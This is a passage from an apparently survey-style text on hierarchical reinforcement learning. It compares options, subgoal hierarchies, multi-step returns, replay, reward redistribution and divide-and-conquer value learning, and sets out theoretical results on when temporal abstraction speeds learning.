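U is the value of arriving in s′ while option o is running. It equals the value of o in s′ if o continues, and the value of the best option available there if o stops. Sutton and colleagues proved that, for Markov options with deterministic policies, this method finds the correct values whichever options the agent runs, provided it keeps trying every action in every state. In the four rooms, an agent that moved at random learned the values of hallway options it had never deliberately run.

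In this version, the agent learns about more options from each step but gives up the long backup, because each update reaches only one step ahead. While an option continues, its value in s comes from its value in s′, just as in flat Q-learning. In the corridor, the reward would again take 100 episodes to reach cell 1. The convergence proof also uses the factor γ, however long the options last.

An agent can use fragments of an option's execution to learn a model of that option, meaning its expected reward and a discounted prediction of where it ends. A planner can then use the model for long backups. Sutton and colleagues found that intra-option updates learned such models faster than updates from completed runs alone.

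Researchers are still working out how quickly intra-option methods converge. When the agent maximises its average reward per step, there is no discount factor to shrink the error. For this setting, *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (2026) proves that several successive intra-option backups together shrink the span of the error, which is the gap between its largest and smallest values.

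### Several levels and subgoals

An option's policy can choose other options instead of primitive actions, so options can form several levels. In a building, options at one level might cross single rooms, and options at the next might cross whole floors. In a corridor of 1,000 cells, a top-level option could cover 100 cells by running ten options of ten cells each. The path length is then ten at every level, compared with 1,000 for a flat agent. Because each top-level option lasts 100 steps, one sweep at the top level with γ = 0.99 cuts the error to 37% of its previous value.

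These figures are for lower levels that are already trained. One way to train them is with a subgoal hierarchy, in which the higher level chooses a state to reach and the lower level gets its own reward for reaching it. Klissarov and colleagues point out that each subgoal defines an option. The option's policy is the lower level's behavior in pursuit of that state, and the option typically ends when the state is reached or a time limit runs out.

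An early example is *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, in which Dayan and Hinton (1992) arranged Q-learners as managers and sub-managers. Managers set tasks for the learners below them and reward them for completing these tasks, even if the tasks are useless for the overall goal. If a manager in the corridor sets cell 20 as the task, the sub-manager earns its reward for getting there, wherever the door is. The manager has to learn for itself whether cell 20 was a sensible choice. The sub-manager's credit assignment therefore covers only the path to its subgoal.

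Committing to a subtask until it is finished is risky when actions have random results. A robot pushed into the wrong room might carry on with a subtask that no longer makes sense. *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* (Kaelbling, 1993) avoids this with the HDG ("hierarchical distance to goal") algorithm, which divides the states into regions, each around a landmark. The agent learns the expected number of steps to nearby states and to neighbouring landmarks, and a shortest-path calculation combines these distances into routes. At each step the agent heads for the next landmark on its route, but it changes its target as soon as it enters a new region.

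HDG also learns about many targets at once, since each step updates the distances to all the states in the region and to the neighbouring landmarks. In Kaelbling's grid world, it learned faster than the flat version at first but ended up performing somewhat worse, partly because its routes had to follow the landmarks.

When all levels learn together, a good subgoal looks bad to the higher level if the lower level cannot reach it yet. Levy, Platt and Saenko (2018), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight*, dealt with this by changing the recorded subgoal after each attempt. If the higher level sets cell 20 as the subgoal and the lower level ends up in cell 14, the higher level learns as if it had chosen cell 14. After each step, the lower level also updates its values for every possible subgoal, not just the one it was pursuing.

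Levy and colleagues explain the benefit with a row of five squares. The agent starts in square 1, the goal is square 5, and the higher level sets subgoals up to two moves away. As in the corridor calculation, the agent always moves right.

1. In the first episode, the lower level learns the moves from square 2 to square 3 and from square 4 to square 5. The higher level learns to choose square 5 when the agent is in square 3.
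2. In the second episode, the lower level learns how to start the two-move trips from squares 1 and 3. The higher level learns to choose square 3 when the agent is in square 1.

Two episodes are enough for the hierarchy, whereas a flat Q-learner that uses each step once needs four.

By the same reasoning, if each of three levels has a path of ten decisions in the corridor of 1,000 cells, ten straight walks can train all three at once, while the flat learner needs 1,000. With L levels of equal path length, the number of episodes falls from d to the L-th root of d. This saves experience but takes extra computation, because the learner updates every possible subgoal after each step. Levy and colleagues found that in a row of nine squares without the forced moves, three levels came close to perfect success after three episodes, compared with eight for flat Q-learning.

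### Adding options or replacing primitive actions

A designer can add options to the primitive actions or replace those actions with options. Replacing them guarantees the faster factor γᵏ, but the agent may be unable to follow the best policy, as happened when the goal lay in the middle of a room. Adding options keeps the best policy available but gives the planner more choices to evaluate, and the guaranteed factor is again γ.

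Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions* (1998), using a maze with 121 states and 11 rooms in which a robot had to reach a goal at the lowest cost. Their macro-actions are options, each a policy for one room that stops when the robot leaves the room. When they replaced the primitive actions with macro-actions, they also removed every state except those at the boundaries between rooms, because the robot makes decisions only there.

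| Planning model | Choices | States | Seconds per sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | primitive actions | all | 0.045 |
| Options added | primitive actions and options | all | 0.12 |
| Actions replaced | options only | room boundaries | 0.019 |

Replacing primitive actions with options cut the time per sweep by more than half, reduced the time to reach good values, and gave nearly optimal policies. Adding options to the primitive actions made each sweep take almost three times as long. It still sped up planning overall when the initial value estimates were lower than the true values, but slowed it when they were too high.

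In the corridor, for example, suppose γ = 0.9 and every estimate starts at 1, although the true value of cell 1 is only about 0.00003. A backup through a single move gives 0.9, and a backup through a ten-step option gives 0.35. The option's estimate is closer to the truth, but value iteration keeps the larger one. If the estimates start at zero, value iteration keeps the option's estimate instead, because the option's backup reaches the distant reward first.

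In *Decision-theoretic Planning with Temporally Abstract Actions*, Hauskrecht and colleagues proved in general that adding options cannot reduce the number of sweeps if the initial value estimates are nowhere below the true values. If the estimates are nowhere above the true values, adding options cannot increase the number of sweeps, though the extra work per sweep may still outweigh the benefit. This matters in practice because designers often choose optimistic initial values to make an agent try unfamiliar actions.

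Mann and colleagues found that a few well-placed options can be enough to speed up planning when the value estimates stay pessimistic. Suppose the planner has optimal ten-step options in some states, and an optimal policy can reach one of those states from anywhere within four decisions. After 50 sweeps, the part of Mann and colleagues' error bound that shrinks with planning is then as small as it would be after 140 sweeps with primitive actions alone. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (2018) studies how to choose which options to add, and notes that options that help planning may not help learning.

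With replacement, the quality of the options sets a limit on the result. Hauskrecht and colleagues considered a planner that builds one option per room from estimates of how much each exit is worth. If these estimates are wrong by at most ε, the resulting policy falls short of the best by at most

2εγ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the bound is 198ε. If every option lasts at least ten steps, γ¹⁰ replaces γ and the bound falls to about 19ε, because the planner makes fewer decisions and errors have fewer chances to build up.

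Building options also takes time, which the figures per sweep don't include. Hauskrecht and colleagues included this time in a test that moved the goal to 25 random places in the maze. The planner reused its options in every room except the one with the new goal, where it used primitive actions. It averaged 4.89 seconds per goal, compared with 5.94 seconds when planning with only primitive actions, but its routes were about 8% worse. Preparing the options had taken 24.47 seconds, so they saved time overall only from the 24th goal onwards.

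## Flat methods that carry reward back faster

Ten-step options let a learner in the 100-cell corridor learn the value of the starting cell after ten episodes instead of 100. A flat learner can match this by using longer backups to update its values, while still choosing one move at a time. A comparison with one-step Q-learning alone therefore cannot show that hierarchy speeds up learning, because longer backups might have produced the same speedup.

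### Longer returns and traces

An n-step return sums n observed rewards before it relies on an estimate:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ maxₐ′ Q(sₙ, a′)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ G − Q(s, a) ]

Here sₙ is the state n steps later. If the episode ends sooner, G is the discounted sum of the rewards up to the end. The target has the same form as the backup for an option that lasts n steps, but the n-step update changes the value of the first primitive action rather than the value of an option. The agent still makes a new decision at every step.

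With n = 10 and α = 1, the first straight walk gives cells 91 to 100 their correct values. The second does the same for cells 81 to 90, and the tenth reaches cell 1. If n covers the whole episode, the learner uses the full return, as in Monte Carlo learning, and one walk is enough for all 100 cells.

Eligibility traces avoid the choice of a single n. Each table entry has a trace e, a number that records how recently the agent visited that state and took that action. At every step the agent multiplies all traces by γλ, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1, and adds 1 to the trace of the current entry. It then computes the usual one-step error δ, the bracket in the Q-learning update, and changes every entry in proportion to its trace:

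every Q ← Q + αδe

With λ = 0, this is one-step Q-learning. With λ = 1, it gives the same result as the full return on a straight walk. For values of λ in between, the traces approximate a weighted average of all n-step returns, in which the n-step return has weight (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹ (de Vries, 2021, *Hierarchical Multistep and Q(λ)*). For λ = 0.9, the average n is ten.

The reward now reaches cell 1 in the first episode, but the trace has faded by then. With λ = 0.9 and α = 1, cell 1 gets only 0.9⁹⁹ of its final value, or about 0.003%, in that episode and doesn't pass half until episode 11.

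### Replaying experience in a better order

Experience replay, which Long-Ji Lin developed in the early 1990s, stores past steps so that the agent can learn from them again. In the corridor with α = 1, replaying one walk in reverse carries the reward back to the start in 100 updates, while replaying its steps in random order takes 10,000 on average. Lin recommended replaying episodes backwards, but people who train neural networks usually sample stored steps at random, because successive steps from one episode are similar and make training unstable.

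A smaller step size removes much of the benefit of reverse order. With α = 0.5, the first reverse pass gives cell 100 half its final value, cell 99 a quarter, and cell 1 almost nothing. After k passes, the fraction of its final value that cell 1 has reached equals the probability of tossing 100 heads before k tails with a fair coin, so cell 1 takes 100 passes to reach half. But the agent can make all these passes over the same stored walk.

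Prioritised sweeping, which Moore and Atkeson published in 1993, chooses a good order for updates automatically. The agent learns a model of which states lead to which, and keeps a queue of states ranked by how much an update would change their values. Whenever a state's value changes, the states that lead to it join the queue. In the corridor, a change to the value of cell 100 leads to an update of cell 99, then cell 98, and so on back to the start. The method can also work backwards along routes that combine parts of different episodes. However, it needs a model, which is difficult to learn when states are camera images. Prioritised experience replay, a later, related method, needs no model and replays the stored steps with the largest errors more often.

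The table shows how many episodes each method needs before cell 1 has at least half its final value, if the agent always walks straight to the door.

| Method | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One-step Q-learning | 100 | 199 |
| Ten-step options | 10 | 19 |
| Ten-step returns | 10 | 19 |
| Eligibility traces, λ = 0.9 | 11 | 21 |
| Full return | 1 | 1 |
| One reverse replay after each episode | 1 | 100 |

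Ten-step returns match ten-step options exactly. In a predictable corridor with a single reward, the full return beats both.

### What long returns cost

Long returns are noisy because they include the randomness of every step. Suppose each move in the corridor also gives a reward of +0.1 or −0.1 at random, and there is no discounting. Over 100 moves, the sum of these random rewards has a standard deviation of 1, as large as the reward at the door. The agent would need to average about 100 episodes to reduce the noise to 0.1. Over ten steps, the standard deviation is only 0.32, but a ten-step return relies on an estimate for the rest of the path.

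Another problem arises in off-policy learning, when the data come from a different policy than the one the agent is evaluating. Suppose the agent explores by moving randomly 10% of the time, so 5% of its moves go left. One such mistake within ten moves wastes two of them. With γ = 0.9, this reduces the ten-step target to 81% of the correct value. More data does not remove this bias, because the agent keeps making mistakes at the same rate.

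The agent can correct for the difference by weighting each return by how much more likely its actions are under the policy being evaluated. But only 0.6% of 100-move stretches contain no mistake. Each of those would get a weight of about 169 and all the others a weight of zero, so the average would be correct in expectation but extremely noisy.

Watkins's Q(λ), the original version of Q-learning with traces, instead sets all earlier traces to zero whenever the agent takes an action that does not have the highest estimated value. Tree-Backup, a related method from 2000, averages over the actions the evaluated policy might take at each step, and it also stops where that policy would never have taken the recorded action. Cutting traces avoids the bias but shortens the backups. If 5% of the agent's actions do not have the highest estimated value, a trace in Q(λ) lasts 20 moves on average, however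 high the designer sets λ.

Options can avoid this problem because an option backup estimates the value of starting the option, and whatever the agent does until the option ends is a fair sample of what that option does. The agent needs no correction for the moves inside the option, as long as the option's policy has not changed since. De Vries extended this argument to the hindsight method of Levy and colleagues, in which the higher level learns as if it had chosen the state that the agent reached. A trace at the higher level continues if that level would have chosen the same state, whatever moves led there. A mistake can still cut the trace if it leads the agent to a state the higher level would not have chosen.

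De Vries tested the idea by comparing learners with one, two and three levels in six small grid worlds, with 100 runs per setting. Extra levels generally helped, or at least did no harm, in layouts with rooms or narrow passages, but they slowed learning on an open 20-by-20 grid. In a separate test, de Vries made the backups reach equally far by giving the flat learner three times as many steps per return as a two-level learner whose jumps covered three steps. The two-level learner usually did as well or better.

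These results do not show that avoiding cuts caused the gains. De Vries also tested learners that made no off-policy corrections, so their returns were never cut short, and some differences between flat and hierarchical agents remained. The hierarchical agents also held on to their subgoals during training, which changed how they explored and what data they collected. According to de Vries, an earlier option method by Jain and Precup, which used traces, still suffered from cutting because it did not train its levels independently.

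### Sending credit straight to an earlier decision

In 2018, two research groups published methods that skip the steps between a decision and its consequence. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) moved the reward by training a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, to predict an episode's total reward from the steps so far. Each change in the prediction becomes the reward for the step that caused it.

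At the fork with a door in only one corridor, an agent that chooses at random succeeds half the time, so the network should predict 0.5 before the choice, then 1 in the right corridor or 0 in the wrong one. The choice gets an immediate reward of +0.5 or −0.5, and the later steps get nothing. The agent can learn which corridor to take by averaging these rewards. If the predictions are wrong, a correction at the end keeps each episode's total reward the same, so the best policy does not change.

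The researchers tested this on small tasks with delays of tens of steps. In one, the agent could defuse a bomb for a reward at the end of the episode or run away for a small immediate reward. The task used a 31-by-31 grid, which limited the delay to 30 steps. In another, the first two of 20 moves determined whether the agent lost 50 points immediately and gained 150 at the end, or simply gained 50. RUDDER learned faster than eligibility traces in both tasks, and in the bomb task its advantage appeared to grow exponentially with the delay. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also state that one-step methods need exponentially many updates as the delay grows. That cannot be true for every task and step size, since the corridor with a fixed α needs only quadratically many.

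The researchers compared a standard learning method with and without redistribution on 52 Atari video games, using the same exploration strategy for both. Redistribution sped up learning in 32 games and raised final scores in 29. Tossing a coin for each game would produce a split at least as uneven as 29 to 23 about half the time, so the second result is weak evidence for a general benefit. The gains were clearer in four games the researchers had selected for their delayed rewards, such as Bowling. The drawbacks they list are the extra time to train the network, its difficulty with very long sequences, and the false rewards it may introduce.

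*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) used the agent's memory to find the earlier decision. The agent stores a summary of each moment and looks up relevant summaries when it predicts future reward. If a prediction relies strongly on an earlier moment, the algorithm adds part of the later value estimate to the reward at that moment. It skips very recent moments, which ordinary learning can already handle.

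In the main task, the agent had to find a coloured square in a small maze, spend 30 seconds collecting apples, and then pick the matching colour from four squares. At 15 frames per second, the apple phase lasted 450 steps. Each apple was worth five points, and the total from apples had a standard deviation of about 25. Only the agent with value transport learned to look for the coloured square. It also learned the task when the apple phase lasted 60 seconds, or 900 steps.

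A second task shows that noise can do more harm than delay. The agent had to pick up a key before the apple phase and use it to open a door afterwards. With γ = 1, even a simpler agent without the separate memory store learned the task when the apple rewards varied little, but it did worse as they varied more. Value transport reduced the variance of the return in the first phase almost a hundredfold, because the return no longer included all the apple rewards in between.

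Value transport cannot help until the agent has picked up the key by chance and received the reward. It can also send value to moments that had nothing to do with the outcome. Hung and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the same agent without transport on a set of ordinary tasks, and slightly worse on one of them. Unlike RUDDER's redistribution, value transport does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

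Later researchers tried other ways to connect distant actions and outcomes. Pignatelli and colleagues list methods that use associative memory, compare an outcome with the one another action would have led to, plan with a model, or learn parts of the learning rule itself.

### Learning by divide and conquer

Recent work on goal-reaching tasks shortens the chain of estimates by joining two halves of a path. The agent learns a value V(s, g) for every pair of a start s and a goal g. If every move has a certain result, and reaching the goal pays 1 on arrival, this value can be written as γᵈ, where d is the number of steps on the shortest route. A route through some intermediate state w cannot be shorter than the best route, so

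V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) × V(w, g)

The two sides are equal if w lies on a shortest route. The learner can therefore set V(s, g) to the largest product over all midpoints w. Kaelbling used this property in 1993. In the corridor, one walk gives the values of all one-step trips. The first round of joining gives all two-step trips, the second all four-step trips, and the seventh covers the full 100 steps, since 2⁷ is 128. In general, the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the path length.

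Joining paths reduces the number of rounds, but joining single steps into a path from cell 1 to the door still takes 99 joins, about as many updates as reverse replay. Errors do not necessarily shrink either. If every join overstated the distance by the same amount, 99 joins would add up to the same total error as 99 one-step backups. Fewer rounds help when each estimate can improve only after others have, as in a neural network that learns gradually.

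*Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) made the idea work on simulated robots, learning from fixed datasets of about a billion steps. The main obstacle had been the maximum over midpoints, which selects whichever midpoint the network overestimates most. The method considers only midpoints that lie between the start and the goal on a recorded path, and it replaces the strict maximum with a regression that favours higher targets. The agent is still flat because it uses midpoints only to learn values and chooses every primitive action itself.

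In one task, a humanoid robot had up to 4,000 steps to cross a giant maze. In two others, a robot arm pressed buttons to solve a light puzzle. Transitive RL did much better than one-step learning on all three tasks, and better than full returns on the puzzles. When Park and colleagues chose the best n for each task, n-step returns did as well as Transitive RL, which has the practical advantage of not requiring a search for n.

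*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) presents DCRL, a method that sets an explicit order for learning. DCRL repeatedly splits a recorded path at its midpoint until only single steps remain, then trains the network on short pieces before the longer ones that depend on them. Because it does not choose among midpoints, these updates learn the length of the recorded route, including any detours. A separate n-step update finds shortcuts by combining parts of different paths. The table gives the paper's success rates in percent, including those for SHARSA, the strongest hierarchical method in the comparison.

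| Task | One-step | n-step | Full return | Transitive RL | DCRL | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant humanoid maze | 3 | 78 | 79 | 79 | 93 | 42 |
| Puzzle, 20 buttons | 19 | 92 | 47 | 97 | 100 | 90 |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 13 | 53 | 37 | 51 | 87 | 55 |
| Four cubes | 20 | 21 | 1 | 0 | 37 | 74 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

A path of 2,048 steps needs 31 successive bootstraps with 64-step returns and five with DCRL. In a controlled test with paths of 256 to 2,048 steps, DCRL's errors stayed nearly constant as the path grew, while those of n-step learning and of Transitive RL with n-step updates rose quickly. The order of training seems to matter more than splitting paths into equal halves. In the humanoid maze, splitting paths at random points left success at 92%, but training on long pieces before short ones cut it to 18%. DCRL also depends on its n-step updates.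 With n set to 1 or 5, it did no better than ordinary n-step learning.

Random outcomes can make these methods underestimate the distance to a goal. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teleporter that sends the agent either next to the goal or to the far end of a ten-step corridor, with equal probability. Divide and conquer treats the lucky result as one the agent can choose, so it estimates that the goal is two steps away. The correct value corresponds to 6.4 steps when γ = 0.99. More data does not correct the error. Transitive RL also never updates its estimate for a start and goal that do not appear on the same recorded path.

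Their solution adds one-step backups, which average over random outcomes and work for any pair of start and goal. This raised average success from 32.5% to 42.2% in mazes with teleporters, and from 9.8% to 35.2% on tasks where the agent had to combine short recorded paths. But Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that value again travels one step at a time where no recorded path connects a start to a goal. Park and colleagues leave open whether divide and conquer can extend beyond goal-reaching to tasks with general rewards.

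The cube tasks, in which a robot arm has to rearrange four or eight cubes, are the main exception to the flat methods' success. SHARSA succeeded at least twice as often as DCRL on both. These tasks have shorter horizons than the giant maze, where DCRL won easily, so Jeon and Lee conclude that horizon length cannot be the only source of difficulty.

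## What proofs say about when temporal abstraction pays

Extra options shorten the path to the reward, but they also give the agent more choices at every decision. Li and colleagues weigh these two effects against each other in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, the paper that tied the number of value-iteration sweeps to the distance from the goal. They define

learning difficulty = number of actions × average length of the shortest solution

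A solution is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to the goal.

With four actions and a path of 100 steps, the learning difficulty is 400. Adding four macro-actions of ten steps each gives the agent eight actions. If the path then shrinks to 10 decisions, the difficulty drops to 80, but if the macro-actions seldom fit and the path shrinks only to 60, it rises to 480. Because the number of actions has doubled, the difficulty falls only if the path shrinks by more than half.

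The theorems below are about learning difficulty, an estimate of how much experience a learner needs. The evidence for this estimate is the correlations on puzzles and grid worlds described earlier. The theorems assume that actions are deterministic, that the only reward is at the goal, and that the designer adds skills (Li and colleagues' term for both macro-actions and options) without removing any primitive actions.

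### Solutions that do not compress

Macro-actions shorten solutions much as abbreviations shorten a text, so they help only if the same sequences recur. Sequences recur often in a corridor, but long ones rarely recur when an agent must open many safes, each with its own random code of 100 presses on a four-button keypad. A given ten-press sequence matches the next ten presses of a code about once in a million times. A macro-action for that sequence would almost never shorten the solution, yet the agent would have to consider it at every decision.

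Li and colleagues capture this with a measure called incompressibility. It compares two lengths in bits:

- Writing out a solution action by action takes d log₂ A bits, where d is the average solution length and A the number of actions. For the safes, this is 100 × 2 = 200 bits.
- Identifying which starting state the agent faces takes H bits on average, where H is the entropy of the starting states. If all 4¹⁰⁰ codes are equally likely, this is also 200 bits.

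The ratio of H to d log₂ A is 1 for these safes, so there is nothing to compress. If the warehouse held only 16 safes, four bits would identify the right one and the ratio would be 0.02. The full definition also allows for the cost of marking where a solution ends:

IC = the largest value, over all ε between 0 and 1, of [H − log((1 − ε)/ε)] / [d log(A/(1 − ε))]

For long solutions the correction is small. It lowers the value for the random codes from 1 to 0.96.

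Theorem 4.2 uses this measure to limit what skills can achieve. If a task has A₀ primitive actions, and A₊ actions once the designer has added skills, then

new learning difficulty / old learning difficulty ≥ (A₊ log A₀) / (A₀ log A₊) × IC

The proof is short apart from its handling of end markers. Any encoding of the solutions uses at least H bits on average. A solution of d₊ choices among A₊ actions takes d₊ log A₊ bits, so d₊ must be at least H / log A₊. Multiplying this bound by A₊ and dividing by the old difficulty gives the theorem.

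When the number of actions rises from four to eight, the factor multiplying the incompressibility, IC, is 4/3. The drop from 400 to 80 in the example is a ratio of 0.2, so it is possible only if the task's incompressibility is at most 0.15. If the incompressibility is above 0.75, no set of four macro-actions can reduce the difficulty.

With three or more primitive actions, the factor is greater than 1 no matter how many skills the designer adds. So if incompressibility (IC) is close enough to 1, every possible set of macro-actions makes learning harder. For four primitive actions, Li and colleagues show that this happens when IC is about 0.94 or more, as it is for the safes. The result also requires that no action sequence solves two different states.

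Options can avoid the limit because their actions depend on the state. H in the theorem is the entropy of the shortest solutions written with the skills. Macro-actions keep different solutions different, so H stays the same. But if an agent can start anywhere in a corridor and has the option "walk to the end", every cell has the same one-choice solution and H falls to zero. In the extreme case, a single option that solves every state would cut the difficulty in the example from 400 to 5. But the agent would have to learn the whole task first to acquire that option, and the measure doesn't count that learning.

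Li and colleagues also extended Theorem 4.2 to actions with random results. In this version, the solution length is an average over several short action sequences, weighted by how likely each is to succeed.

### Why skills help exploration more

For exploration, Li and colleagues average −log q over the starting states, where q is again a random policy's chance of success in one episode. Extra actions add to the learning difficulty because the agent has to evaluate each of them in every state. Random exploration carries no such automatic charge, since all that matters is whether random choices reach the goal more often than before. The corresponding bound for macro-actions is

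new exploration difficulty / old exploration difficulty ≥ IC

with ε fixed in the definition of IC. The factor that penalised extra actions is missing, so this bound never rules out an improvement.

In the resetting chain of 20 states, the choice of macro-actions can greatly change how often a random agent succeeds. Suppose the same primitive action is correct in every state. With only primitive actions, the agent reaches the end once in about a million attempts. Adding a macro-action that makes ten correct moves raises this to about once in nine attempts. Adding instead two macro-actions that always end back at the start lowers it to about once in a trillion. *Meta-learning how to Share Credit among Macro-Actions* (2025) raises the same concern that, although having fewer decisions makes it easier to see which ones mattered, having more choices per decision can make exploration considerably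 harder.

In some tasks every set of macro-actions harms exploration. Suppose every sequence of presses, of any length, opens exactly one safe, and all codes of the same length are equally likely. Random pressing already spreads the agent's attempts as the codes are spread, so macro-actions can only favour some codes at the expense of others. By Li and colleagues' Theorem 5.7, the geometric mean of the number of episodes needed is then at least 28% higher with eight actions than with four.

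Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that skills are better suited to exploration than to learning from existing experience. They base this on the missing penalty and on a proof that every highly incompressible task has some set of skills that makes learning harder and exploration easier. Their construction adds a huge number of skills, each of which jumps straight to the goal from some states and does nothing in others. Choosing skills at random then often reaches the goal, but a learner has a huge number of actions to evaluate. Because these skills are so artificial, the proof gives little indication of how often skills help exploration but hurt learning in practice.

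### Four tests of the theory

Li and colleagues tested the theory on the same two grid worlds and two puzzles, using the best of the 31 sets of macro-actions for each. The macro-actions tended to help less on less compressible tasks. They then tried options found by LOVE, which looks for options that shorten recorded solutions. The table gives the experience needed with the options as a fraction of the experience needed without them, averaged over five runs.

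| Task | Incompressibility | Experience with options ÷ without |
|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking, a small grid with a cliff to avoid | 0.0000 | 0.000007 |
| CompILE2, a grid with two objects to collect in order | 0.1475 | 0.00023 |
| 8-puzzle | 0.5157 | 0.64 |
| 2 × 2 Rubik's cube | 0.8072 | 0.73 |

The order is as predicted, but the tasks also differ in how many starting states they have. CliffWalking always starts in the same corner, so a single macro-action of 13 moves can contain the entire solution, and another method, LEMMA, found that macro-action. CompILE2 has only 59 starting states, while the 8-puzzle has about 181,000 and the cube 3.7 million. LEMMA proposed no macro-actions for the cube.

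The gains on the two puzzles are uncertain, with reported errors of 0.19 and 0.17. Li and colleagues recorded a ratio of 1 whenever the options failed to help. This fits an agent that can ignore its options, but it means the averages cannot show any harm from them. The paper does not state whether the ratios include the experience spent on finding the options.

### The permanent cost of a limited set of options

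Li and colleagues always keep the primitive actions available. If options replace them and rule out the best policy, the agent gets less reward than the best policy would, even after it has finished learning.

Theorists often measure learning by regret, the reward an agent misses out on compared with one that follows the best policy from the start. Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, split the regret of an agent that chooses only among given options into two parts:

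regret = regret against the best policy the options allow + T × (ρ − ρ′)

T is the number of steps so far, ρ is the average reward per step of the best policy, and ρ′ is the average reward per step of the best policy the options allow. The first part is the reward lost while learning to use the options. The second is a loss that grows at the same rate forever.

For example, suppose a flat agent's regret after T steps is 50√T. Options reduce the regret from learning to 10√T, but the best policy they allow earns 0.01 less per step, which adds 0.01T. The agent with options has lower total regret for the first 16 million steps and higher total regret after that.

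In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) use this result to argue for a wider range of options. The permanent loss can arise wherever the agent visits a state where no option matches the best policy for the next few steps. They therefore let the higher level blend several reward functions into new behaviours, though they attribute the gains in the game NetHack to exploration.

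Some of the loss comes from committing to an option until it ends. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separate the effect of commitment when the agent acts from its effect on what the agent learns. In their grid-world example each step costs 1, and the average number of steps depends on both:

| Policy trained for | Run with commitment | Run with a new choice at every step |
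|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 12 | 11 |
| A new choice at every step | 14 | 8 |

Letting the original policy switch options saves one step, and retraining it for switching saves three more. Liu and Jing prove that, in general, for two-level hierarchies with all other policies fixed, switching never hurts a policy that is optimal under commitment, and retraining for switching never does worse than switching alone. An agent can therefore explore with long, committed options while learning a policy that reconsiders its option at every step.

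### When given options speed up learning

To compare the learning part, Fruit and Lazaric derived an upper bound on regret for an algorithm that chooses among options and set it beside the known bound for the version that uses primitive actions. They assumed that the options allow the best policy, that there are no more options than primitive actions, and that no option can last longer than a fixed maximum. In the long run, the bound with options is then at least as good if

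(D′√S + T_max) / (D√(Sτ)) ≤ 1

Here S is the number of states, T_max is the longest time an option can last, and τ is the shortest average duration of any option. D is the diameter, the average time the quickest route takes between the two states that are furthest apart. D′ is the diameter for an agent that can use only the options. Long options make τ large, which helps only if the agent can still reach every state about as quickly as before.

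Fruit and Lazaric illustrate this with a square grid, d cells on each side, and four options that move the agent left, right, up or down. Each option stops after a random number of steps between 1 and m. Because an option can stop after a single step, the agent can still reach any cell, and the diameter grows by at most m(m + 1). On a large grid, the ratio of the two bounds is at most about

(1 + 2m²/d) × √(2/(m + 1))

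With d = 400 and m = 10, this is 0.64. If the options always last exactly m steps, the agent may be unable to reach a neighbouring cell until the task happens to restart it somewhere else. The diameter then grows by a factor of up to 1 + m², or 101 for m = 10, and no choice of m meets the condition. The agent can still take the shortest route to the target, so it loses nothing permanently, but it explores much less efficiently.

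Simulations with the stoppable options followed the same pattern. As m increased, regret first fell relative to the flat learner's, then rose and eventually exceeded it. Larger grids favoured longer options.

The comparison is between upper bounds, which may not reflect the actual regret, although Fruit and Lazaric point out that both bounds come from similar techniques and have nearly matching lower bounds. If an option can revisit a state before it stops, its duration has no fixed limit, and the bound with options eventually becomes worse than the flat one. Fruit and Lazaric leave open whether this is a weakness of options or only of the proof. *Regret Minimization in MDPs with Options without Prior Knowledge* (2017) adds the practical difficulty that the algorithm must know in advance certain parameters of how each option's reward and duration vary.

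### Paying for options the agent has to learn

Fruit and Lazaric's agent is given its options. Most agents would have to learn them, which could take as much effort as the options save. Several later proofs include that effort, or show how reuse can reduce it.

A building can illustrate all of them. It has 100 rooms that work in the same way, each with 25 cells and four exits. The agent has four primitive actions, and an episode lasts up to 200 steps, enough to cross 20 rooms at ten steps each.

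Wen, Precup and colleagues, in *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2020), study an agent that knows how the states divide into subproblems and which subproblems are equivalent. Before each episode it draws a plausible model of the task from its current beliefs, plans for that model and acts on the plan. For a flat version without this knowledge, the known regret bound over T episodes is proportional to

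H^(3/2) × S × √(AT)

where H is the length of an episode. With the knowledge, M√K replaces S. M is the largest number of states in a subproblem, including its exits, and K is the number of different kinds of subproblem. In the building, M is 29 and K is 1, so a factor of 29 replaces one of 2,500. If all 100 rooms were different, the factor would be 290. It would still be smaller than 2,500 because the agent knows that any move leads to one of at most 29 states.

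The agent learns faster because what it finds out in one room applies to all the others. This saving doesn't come from a shorter path to the reward, since both bounds have the same factor for episode length. The learning bound is also the same when the agent plans with ordinary value iteration over primitive actions, and a flat agent with the same knowledge can reuse what it learns across rooms too.

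In Wen and colleagues' analysis, options reduce computation. The planner prepares a few options for each kind of room, such as one for each exit, and then plans only over the states where the agent enters a room. For the building, with 400 such states and four options per room, their formula gives about 1/38 as much computation as flat planning. If every policy leaves a room by a predictable exit, one option per exit is enough to find the best policy. Otherwise, a poor set of options again causes a permanent loss.

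Robert, Pike-Burke and Faisal, in *Sample Complexity of Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2023), consider a subgoal hierarchy that learns both levels at once. The designer supplies the subgoals, such as the exits of a room, and divides the state into a high-level part (the room) and a low-level part (the position inside it). For a flat learner, a known lower bound on the number of episodes is proportional to SAH²/ε², where ε is the allowed error. For the hierarchical learner they prove a lower bound proportional to the larger of

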